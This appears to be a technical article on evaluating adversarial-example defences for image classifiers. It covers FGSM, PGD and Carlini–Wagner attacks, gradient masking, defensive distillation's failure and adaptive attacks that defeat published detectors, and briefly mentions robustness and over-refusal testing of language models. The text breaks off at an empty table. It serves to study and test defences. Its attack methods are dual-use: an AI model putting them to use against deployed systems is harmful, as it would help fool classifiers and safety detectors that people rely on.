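# Comparing machine-learning models before and after an adversarial defence: matched attacks and illusory improvements

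## What a before-and-after comparison of a defence measures

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (figures also given in the survey *Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

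Goodfellow and his co-authors explain the effect with a simple model that multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size $m$, and an attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. Each change is tiny, but a photograph has tens of thousands of values, and the changes all raise the sum. Neural networks are more complicated, but near any given image they apparently behave enough like this model for the attack to work.

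A defence is any change to a model, or to the system around it, that is meant to make such attacks fail. Researchers usually argue for a defence by attacking a model, adding the defence, attacking again, and reporting how many more inputs the model now gets right. The score can rise because the model became safer, because the attack became worse at finding the model's mistakes, or both. To separate these effects, a tester has to keep the test inputs, the attacker's permitted actions and the definition of success the same, but search anew for attacks that work on the defended model.

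### What has to stay the same

The fixed part, called the threat model, is the attacker's goals, permitted actions and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without a threat model either no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works or a trivial one would.

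Attack goals differ by application. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer. Someone defending a malware scanner may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless.

For images, a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ usually defines what an attacker may do by capping the distance between the altered input and the original. Under the most common distance measure, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, for example 8/255 of the full range. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the overall Euclidean distance instead, and $\ell_0$ limits how many values may change. Scores measured under different norms are not comparable.

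A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Carlini and his co-authors adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker always knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

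Three scores describe a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, but papers differ on whether to divide by all inputs or only by those the model got right to begin with. If an attack lowers accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, its success rate is 41.5% by the first method and 47.5% by the second. Choices about which inputs to count affect published scores. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reports a different score for one defence than its inventors did. The inventors had counted only images that every model in a fixed group classified correctly, whereas Uesato's team drew 1,000 images at random.

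The quantity that everybody is after is the worst-case loss within the perturbation budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input with correct label $y$, $D$ is the distance, $f$ is the model, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula takes the loss under the most damaging permitted change to each input, then averages over inputs. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of inputs on which some permitted change causes a wrong answer. One minus that share is the true robust accuracy.

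The maximum inside the brackets is hard to compute. A few hundred random test inputs give a decent estimate of average accuracy, but no amount of random sampling reliably finds the worst permitted change to an image, and an exact calculation is usually infeasible for networks of realistic size. Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for the maximum, and report the highest value it finds.

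### One gradient step and many

Most white-box attacks search by gradient. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the paper with the panda, uses this information once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down, according to the sign of its gradient. If the loss really were a straight slope around $x$, nothing could do better. It generally bends, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that Goodfellow's team designed the method for speed and never meant it to find the best attack.

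Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

with $\alpha$ the step size and $S$ the set of permitted changes. The projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step overshoots; under $\ell_\infty$ it just clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The search starts from a random point inside the budget, and a careful tester repeats it from several.

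Mądry's team also used PGD for defence. Adversarial training generates attack inputs during training and adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies them correctly. This puts a minimisation over $\theta$ in front of the worst-case formula above. The team trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked it in several ways, each with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

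| Attack | Model used to make the inputs | Accuracy of the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The defended network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The defended network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The defended network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An undefended copy | 86.0% |

Every row uses the same network and perturbation budget. Testing the network only with adversarial inputs made on the undefended copy would have given a robust accuracy of 86.0%, barely below its accuracy with no attack, but Mądry and his co-authors reported the 45.8%.

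### The attack's shortfall

When an attack succeeds, anyone can check that the altered input lies within the perturbation budget and that the model gets it wrong. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust on that input, because a better search might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

Uesato and his co-authors gave this error a name. They call the true adversarial risk of a model minus the risk that a given attack measures the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Stated in terms of accuracy, their definition becomes

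$$M_A(f) = R(f) + s_A(f), \qquad s_A(f)\ge 0$$

where $M_A(f)$ is the robust accuracy that attack $A$ measures on model $f$, $R(f)$ is the true robust accuracy, and $s_A(f)$ is the attack shortfall, the share of inputs on which a successful attack exists and $A$ did not find it. Their definition concerns one model at a time. A before-and-after comparison has two, an undefended model $f$ and a defended model $g$, and subtracting one line from the other gives the measured gain:

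$$M_A(g)-M_A(f) = \big[R(g)-R(f)\big] + \big[s_A(g)-s_A(f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the improvement, and the second is the change in how much the attack misses, which is unrelated to safety.

Suppose that, under the same attack, an undefended model classifies none of 1,000 images correctly and the defended model classifies 600 correctly. The measured gain is 60 percentage points. If an ideal attacker could fool the defended model on all but 50 images, its true robust accuracy is 5%. Then 55 of the 60 points are the attack's shortfall, which comes from the 550 images on which it fails but an ideal attacker would succeed.

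This pattern is to be expected from an attack developed on undefended models. Its inventors tried step sizes, loss functions and numbers of steps until it worked on those models, that is, until $s_A(f)$ was close to zero. When the attack reduces the undefended model's accuracy to exactly 0%, the shortfall is also zero, since two non-negative numbers that sum to zero must both be zero. Nobody had tuned the attack for $g$, which did not exist yet. Carlini and his co-authors point out that people have adapted the available attacks and their default settings to existing defences, so there is a good chance that they will do badly on a new one.

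A designer who tries twenty variants of a defence and keeps the one with the best score is selecting for $M_A(g)$, and a variant can raise that sum through either term. Raising the shortfall is often easier. It may take only gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker although successful attacks still exist. Training can also raise the shortfall without any designer intending it. When Mądry's team trained networks on FGSM inputs with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to resist FGSM but had no robustness to PGD.

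The second bracket could in principle be negative, if the attack searched badly on $f$ and well on $g$, and the comparison would then understate the improvement. So the measured gain is an upper bound on the true gain only when the undefended model's score is at or near zero. If the attack is weak on both models, the measured gain does not bound the true gain in either direction.

One can sometimes estimate the shortfall without running an attack. Mądry and his co-authors point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.7, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier can tell identical rectangles apart. On a task with ten equally common classes, accuracy could therefore not exceed 10%, and a reported 70% would include a shortfall of at least 60 percentage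 points, whatever the defence.

### Two meanings of "attack strength"

Researchers use "strength" for two different properties of an attack, which a before-and-after comparison has to treat in opposite ways. Mądry's team use it for the size of the permitted change when they label a plot of accuracy against growing $\varepsilon$ as showing attacks of different strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call an attack stronger if it searches better at the same $\varepsilon$.

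The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is part of the threat model and must be the same before and after the defence. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the attack easier, so a tester who shrinks it for the "after" test can make the gain look as large as they like. Even when the budgets match, a comparison at a single $\varepsilon$ is limited, because accuracy falls at different rates in different models and their ranking can change with the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked defended models with a standard set of attacks, then varied $\varepsilon$ from its customary value. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places under the $\ell_2$ norm. All ten models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, moved by at least two under $\ell_\infty$. They recommend reporting the whole curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$, as Carlini's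 group had before them.

The search budget is how much computation, how many queries or how much human time the attacker may use. It must be large enough on each model, though it need not be the same on both. Carlini and his co-authors remark that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255, they write, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although in some cases researchers have needed a million. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Their rule of thumb is to double the number of steps and check whether the attack finds anything new.

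Passing that check does not show that an attack is strong either, because a poor search can converge on a poor answer. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at various fixed step sizes and found that the loss flattened out early at mediocre values, which further steps did not improve. They conclude that judging an attack by its number of steps is misleading.

Comparisons between attacks have had the same problem in reverse. Each new attack outperformed its predecessors, but under different settings and with a different number of calls to the model. *AttackBench* (2024) responded with a benchmark that gives every attack the same maximum number of calls. As *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes, it scores each attack by how close it comes, within that limit, to the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack in the pool. The score therefore measures how an attack compares with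 its rivals, but not how far all of them are from the true minimum.

For language models the perturbation budget mostly drops out. An attacker can usually type almost anything into a chat window, so a cap on the distance between two prompts corresponds to no realistic limit. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for such tests, records the consequence: researchers compare attacks under differing numbers of queries, running times and amounts of computation. The toolbox logs all three, and it keeps the effort of finding a prompt apart from the effort of sampling answers to it, because some attacks spend nearly everything on the one and some on the other. (Whether a defence that merely makes the search costlier has achieved anything is a separate dispute.)

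### Four ways to run the second attack

The least computationally demanding way to attack a defended model is to reuse a saved set of inputs made to attack the undefended one. This is a static attack because the inputs are fixed, and a transfer attack because they come from another model. It does not search for new inputs that fool the defended model. Uesato et al. tested a defence that placed a trained denoiser in front of an ImageNet classifier and had won a competition against more than 100 attackers who did not know of it. On inputs made for the classifier alone, with a budget of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, the defended model kept 75% accuracy. Because the denoiser is also a neural network, Uesato et al. then ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier as a single network, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

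Rerunning the same algorithm on the defended model is better than replaying the old inputs, because it searches for inputs that fool the model being tested. Goodfellow's paper contains an early comparison of this kind. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs before adversarial training and 17.9% of fresh FGSM inputs made for the new network afterwards. Replayed inputs, made for the old network, fooled the new one 19.6% of the time. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one working from a substitute. When replayed inputs succeed more often, as they do here by 1.7 percentage points, the white-box attack is missing inputs that would fool the model. Replay is therefore still useful for detecting a weak attack, and Carlini's guide now lists the comparison as a routine check. But a rerun keeps every setting chosen for the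 undefended model, and it can fail simply because one of them, such as the step size, doesn't suit the defended model.

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how the defence works. Uesato's team examined a detector that used a model of natural images and flagged any input the model rated as too improbable. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the detector caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD inputs. The team then added a term to the loss that PGD minimises, so that the attack searched for images that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught none of these images, and the image model rated them as more probable than the unmodified photographs.

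The same method applies to other defences. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) examines AAA-sine, a defence against black-box attackers who use a model's output scores to guide their search. AAA-sine alters the scores so that trying to lower them leads the attacker in the wrong direction. The adaptive attack lowers the scores until it stops making progress, then raises them until it stalls again, and keeps alternating. Accuracy was 61.7% under the earlier attack and 41.5% under the adaptive one, so at least 20 points of the earlier figure were due to the weakness of the attack rather than the robustness of the model.

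An attack is adaptive only in relation to the defence it was designed to break, so it stops being adaptive when the defence changes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that authors commonly tested their own defence by reusing, unaltered, an attack that had broken an earlier one. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a more recent case, in which researchers had tested an improved defence only with the attack that broke its predecessor, and so had not tested the improved version adaptively.

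The most demanding design runs several attacks on both models and keeps the strongest result for each input. Say that attack X leaves 400 of 1,000 images correctly classified and attack Y leaves 350. It is tempting to quote Y, the better attack, and report 35%. But the two may succeed on different images. If only 200 images survive both, an attacker who can try both will fool the model on the other 800, and robust accuracy is at most 20%. The overlap accounts for the gap: both attacks break the same 450 images, X alone breaks another 150, and Y alone another 200. In symbols, with $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, the right quantity is

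$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks and $a(x_i)$ is what attack $a$ makes of input $x_i$. Taking the minimum after the average instead of before it gives the 35%.

In practice the correction is often small, but it is hard to know beforehand when it will be large. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 79.28%. Accuracy under the individual attacks was 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, and it fell to 18.50% when the attacks were combined. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4%. The third attack did not lower this model's accuracy at all, though it does well on many others. Most of the benefit therefore came from using a varied set in which at least one attack happened to suit the defence, and the last two points came from combining results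 image by image. Randomised defences need more care, because an attacker who tries often enough will eventually succeed by chance. For those, Croce and Hein chose for each image the attack that did best on average over five runs.

Adding an attack to the set never raises the measured value, so the shortfall can only shrink or stay the same. The per-image rule also prevents a kind of result that Carlini's group calls useless, in which defence A beats B against attack X but B beats A against attack Y. The comparison has to test both models against every attack in the set, including those built for only one of them. This takes little extra work. For example, an attack with an extra term for fooling a detector becomes the ordinary attack when there is no detector.

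### What the defence costs when nobody attacks

A model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust, because no perturbation changes its output. Its shortfall is zero for every attack. With ten equally common classes, it scores 10% both clean and under attack, which beats an undefended network that scores 0% under attack. Mądry's team found that small networks trained against PGD collapsed to a constant answer, although the same networks learned the task well enough from ordinary data.

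A comparison therefore has to report clean accuracy alongside the gain. The larger CIFAR-10 network in the same paper reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training (the version in the table above). Whether 45.8% accuracy under attack justifies losing about eight points depends on how often attacks come and how much harm each kind of error does. Carlini and his co-authors note that where attacks are rare and do little damage, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much.

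For a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, the corresponding figure is the false-alarm rate, since a detector that rejects everything catches every attack. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, even a 1% rate means about 100 false alarms for each attack the detector could catch. The threshold is also adjustable, so one pair of detection and false-alarm rates describes only one setting. Carlini's guide recommends a curve that shows the trade-off across all settings.

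Language models can also raise false alarms, refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers call this over-refusal, and *AdversariaLLM* includes two sets of safe prompts, of 250 and 1,000, for measuring it. The toolbox's documentation also describes how the comparison can go wrong even when a tester reports both robustness and over-refusal. A model may be robust and overcautious under the system message (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) that its developers used in training, and less of both under a different one. A tester who measures robustness with the first message and over-refusal with the second will credit the defence with a combination of high robustness and low over-refusal that the model doesn't have under either message.

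## 2013 to 2017: Defences tested with attacks made for undefended models

In 2013, groups led by Battista Biggio and by Christian Szegedy showed that neural networks have adversarial examples. Szegedy's group found theirs with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes the search as minimising a weighted sum of the squared distance from the original image and the network's loss for the attacker's chosen wrong label. The search repeats with different weights to find the closest image that fools the network. The group also tried training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, but L-BFGS was too slow for much experimenting. FGSM, introduced in 2014, was fast enough because it takes a single gradient step. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train their MNIST network, which classified most fresh FGSM inputs correctly.

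Many defences proposed over the next three years were supported by the same kind of evidence: a published attack worked well on an ordinary network but poorly on the defended one.

### Single-step training and misleading gradients

Alexey Kurakin and co-authors scaled single-step training up to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on inputs made with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the label with the lowest score. They knew that attacks with several gradient steps still fooled the trained network. But these attacks rarely transfer between networks, so they concluded that the network would resist attackers who could not see its parameters. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this conclusion was wrong, though it was reasonable given the earlier measurements.

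The trouble lies in the training objective. Single-step training lowers the loss on the input that one gradient step produces, and that step depends on the network's own parameters. The loss can fall because no permitted change does much harm any more. It can also fall because the gradient at $x$ no longer points towards the harmful changes, so that

$$L\big(h(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),y\big)\;\ll\;\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(h(x'),y\big)$$

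where $h$ is the network and $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ is the input that the single step produces. Training minimises the left side, while safety depends on the right. A network flexible enough to bend its loss sharply around each training image can make the left side small and leave the right side large.

Tramèr's team measured error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/256. Both networks get 22.0% of unaltered images wrong.

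| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | After single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Strongest attack transferred from other networks | 51.2% | 40.8% |

When measured with the single gradient step, training appears to reduce error by 43 points. When each network is tested with the strongest attack against it in the table, the reduction is half that, 21.5 points, even though none of these attacks computes more than two gradients of the network it targets.

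Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one weakened the attack on the ordinary network but strengthened it on the adversarially trained one. Close to the original image, the adversarially trained network's gradient was therefore less useful to the attack than a random direction. Its gradients were larger on average than before adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed in the wrong direction. An ordinary Inception v3 also misclassified fewer of the inputs made from these gradients (36.4%) than of those made on an undefended Inception v4 (43.8%).

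Nicolas Papernot and several co-authors had already named this kind of failure "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their attack gets around it by not using the defended model's gradients. The attacker sends inputs to the model, trains a substitute on its answers, uses the substitute's gradients to create adversarial inputs, and tries those on the original model. Up to 71.25% of these inputs succeeded against a model adversarially trained with perturbations of 0.15. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the transferred perturbations were larger than those used in training, so part of that figure may come from a bigger perturbation budget. The attack was no longer effective when the training perturbations were 0.3, so training with larger perturbations had apparently done more than hide the gradient.

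Tramèr's team proposed taking some of the training inputs from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot influence. For Inception v3 this lowered the highest error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%. The improvement was limited to transferred attacks, since the method did no better than single-step training against an attacker who can see the parameters. In a 2017 competition whose attackers could not query the defences, a network trained this way came first of 70 in the opening round. The eventual winner, a denoiser, had an average accuracy of 95.3% over all attacks but 11.8% under the worst one. The best worst-case score was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly changed each image before passing it to Tramèr's network.

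Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, later got better results from single-step training. They started each step from a random point and, after six minutes of training, reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. They suspect that earlier attempts failed through "catastrophic overfitting", in which robustness to many-step attacks collapses during training. Tramèr's team had also trained with a random first step, on MNIST, and their model reached over 90% accuracy on that attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

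### Defensive distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence. It works through the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns raw scores $z_i$, called logits, into probabilities:

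$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly over the labels. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for every training image. The defender then trains a second network, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities, and deploys it with the temperature set back to 1.

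The team tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and others had published earlier. JSMA uses gradients to rank pixels and sets the most useful ones to an extreme value. The attack counted as successful if the network gave a chosen wrong label after at most 112 changes. Across 100 images, with nine wrong labels tried for each, distillation at temperature 100 cut the success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unmodified images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The attack succeeded less often at higher temperatures. On MNIST, its success rate was 91% at $T=1$, 24.67% at $T=5$ and 1.34% at $T=20$.

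This was careful work for its time. The team used two datasets, let the attacker see the network, checked clean accuracy, and named other attacks that might still get through. They reasoned that a network should be hard to attack if its output barely changes when its input changes, and distillation had shrunk the gradients by factors of up to $10^{30}$. Papernot and colleagues also argued that existing attacks were approximately optimal whatever the target, so it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowing about the defence. Papernot's own 2016 paper on substitute models raised early doubts by reporting that attacks using these models also got past distillation. A few months later, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation withstood both FGSM and JSMA.

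The weak point is the return to $T=1$ at test time. During training, the softmax receives logits divided by 100, and the network compensates by making them about 100 times larger. At test time, the logits are still large but are no longer divided. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

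Suppose that in an ordinary network the correct label leads the runner-up by 5. The runner-up's probability is then roughly $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. If the lead is 500, the probability is about $10^{-217}$. The 32-bit numbers in which these networks compute cannot hold a positive value below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The same happens to the gradient, because the derivative of the softmax at $T=1$ is

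$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}=F_i\,(\delta_{ij}-F_j)$$

with $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. When one probability is exactly 1 and the others are exactly 0, every one of these derivatives is zero, and an attack that follows them has nowhere to go.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 never changes which one is largest, so the network gives every image, altered or not, the same label as before. It therefore has exactly the same adversarial examples and is no safer. Distillation does more than rescale the logits and might have helped in some other way, but the tiny gradients were not evidence that it did.

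Carlini and Wagner corrected the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax when computing gradients, without changing the network itself. They also changed JSMA's rule for ranking pixels and had it pick one pixel at a time instead of a pair. Taking gradients of the logits directly does not fix JSMA, because JSMA gives equal weight to every label's score. A swing in the score of a very improbable label can therefore stop it from changing a useful pixel, and distillation magnifies those swings. The corrected attack changed 36.4 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image.

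| Attack on MNIST | Ordinary network | Distilled network, $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA, as Papernot's team ran it | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| JSMA, as Carlini and Wagner corrected it | 86% | 96.4% |

The gain from distillation was 95.44 points when measured with the original attack. The stronger attack result for each network is a success rate of 95.89% on the undistilled network and 96.4% on the distilled one, which shows no gain. The original attack's success rate on the distilled network was at least 95.95 points too low, which accounts for the whole improvement. The half-point difference in the other direction is not meaningful, because each team trained its own networks. Carlini and Wagner concede that their own row, read alone, is not quite fair either, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

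### An attack that uses the logits

A month later the same two researchers published a more general method, now known as the Carlini–Wagner attack, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In its $\ell_2$ form it looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where $t$ is the label the attacker wants. As long as some other label outscores $t$, $f$ is positive and pushes the search on. Because $f$ uses logits, an overconfident softmax cannot flatten its gradient. A binary search picks the weight $c$, and $\kappa$ sets how decisively $t$ has to win. The pair compared seven candidates for $f$. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the choice that earlier papers had mostly recommended, and the best candidate was about three times as good.

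The attack succeeded on every image for both ordinary and distilled networks. Because it has no limit on distance, its success rate is less informative than how far it had to move each image. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and randomly chosen target labels, distillation raised the average $\ell_2$ distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* calls this almost no added value. That seems right in absolute terms, though the CIFAR-10 distance rose by 82%. Part of the measured increase may also be due to the attack missing closer adversarial images.

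The temperature experiment is more damaging to the defence. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the steady fall in JSMA's success as $T$ rises, but with their own attack the correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05. The original temperature curve reflected how badly large logits disrupted JSMA, although it had looked like good evidence that distillation worked because the effect grew with temperature.

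An attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients, because images made on an ordinary network transferred to it almost every time once $\kappa$ reached 40. For transfer between two ordinary networks, a $\kappa$ of about 20 was enough. FGSM still failed after division by $T$, for reasons the pair could not explain. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that attacks as simple as a targeted version of the gradient sign method get past distillation. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that Papernot's team extended the defence to deal with its numerical instabilities.

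### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Since nobody could get networks to classify adversarial inputs correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test ten such detectors from seven papers. They distinguished attackers by knowledge, as Biggio's group had done in 2013. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier and does not know that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, trains a copy on separate data, and attacks the copy in the hope that the same inputs will also fool the original.

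The published results relied mostly on FGSM, JSMA and L-BFGS. The zero-knowledge tests changed only the attack, using a better one, and six of the ten detectors did much worse. One detector, by Jan Hendrik Metzen and co-authors, reads the inner layers of the classifier. It caught 99% of inputs made with FGSM and JSMA, but only 81% of those made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. Another detector, a statistical test, seemed to work on MNIST only because the borders of the digit images are almost always black and the attacks had put faint grey there. On CIFAR-10 it found no difference between clean and adversarial images.

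For perfect knowledge, Carlini and Wagner folded classifier and detector into one network with an extra label, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\[2pt] \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

Here $Z_F$ holds the classifier's logits for the $N$ real labels, and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags an input. When that happens, the extra label's logit is the highest real logit multiplied by more than one, so $G$ outputs the extra label. An ordinary targeted attack that makes $G$ output a real label therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

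| Detector | Data | Zero-knowledge attack | Average distance for a perfect-knowledge attack, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label learned in training | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% detection accuracy | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Density of last-layer values | MNIST | Effective | 2.05 → 3.81 |
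| Disagreement under dropout | MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Disagreement under dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | Fivefold rise, to 1.1 |

All ten detectors failed at this level. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two added a useful amount only on simple data. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks from someone unaware of it, but increased the distance an informed attacker needed by only 10%. The density detector did best on MNIST and was useless on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of adversarial images as more typical than the originals.

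The dropout detector runs each image through the network about 30 times with random units switched off, and flags the image if the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, built on $G$, did poorly, and the detector still caught 60% of its images. They found that the detector's uncertainty score is computed from probabilities, not logits, so its scale varies too much for the optimiser. They then fixed several random versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them misclassify in the same way, which succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at the first attack, they would have reported that the defence was partly successful against an adaptive attack. Despite the second attack's success, they considered this the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken.

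The attacker's limited knowledge did very little to protect the defences. Attacks made on a copy transferred to the extra-label detector 98% of the time, at a distance only 4% greater than without the defence. Against dropout on MNIST, the transfer rate was 90%, rising to 98% when the distance was increased by 15%.

One of the ten failed for a different reason, its choice of baseline. Arjun Bhagoji and co-authors had compressed each digit image to a few principal components before classifying it. The best setting made their network nearly three times as hard to attack as the same network without compression. But compression required a fully connected network, and almost any undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to attack. When Carlini and Wagner applied a version of the compression to a convolutional network, it did not help.

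Carlini and Wagner had included zero-knowledge attackers, who don't know about the defence, because a detector that fails against them will also fail against attackers who know more. They meant passing this test to be only weak evidence that a detector works. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues write that the pair regret not making this explicit, and they ask researchers to stop citing the study as support for testing against such attackers.

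### Combining weak defences

Imperfect defences might stop more attacks when combined. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on two defences designed as combinations and on one they assembled from three of the detectors above. An attacker who knew the defence succeeded on every image they tried, so the informative figure is again the distance between the original and altered images.

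Their own combination rejects an image if any of its three detectors flags it. To attack it, they reused the function $G$ with the highest of the three detector scores. The average distance on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, still too small to see. The detectors' misses were far from independent, as images built to fool only Metzen's detector also fooled the density detector 92% of the time. Images built to fool only the density detector fooled Metzen's just 18% of the time, so transfer explains only part of the failure, and an attacker who optimises against all three at once does not depend on it.

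Feature squeezing, one of the purpose-built combinations, compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on two simplified copies, one with fewer colour levels and one blurred by a median filter. Large disagreement means rejection. The two simplifications should complement each other, because reducing colours wipes out small changes to many pixels, and the filter wipes out large changes to a few. He and colleagues measured these average distances:

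| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
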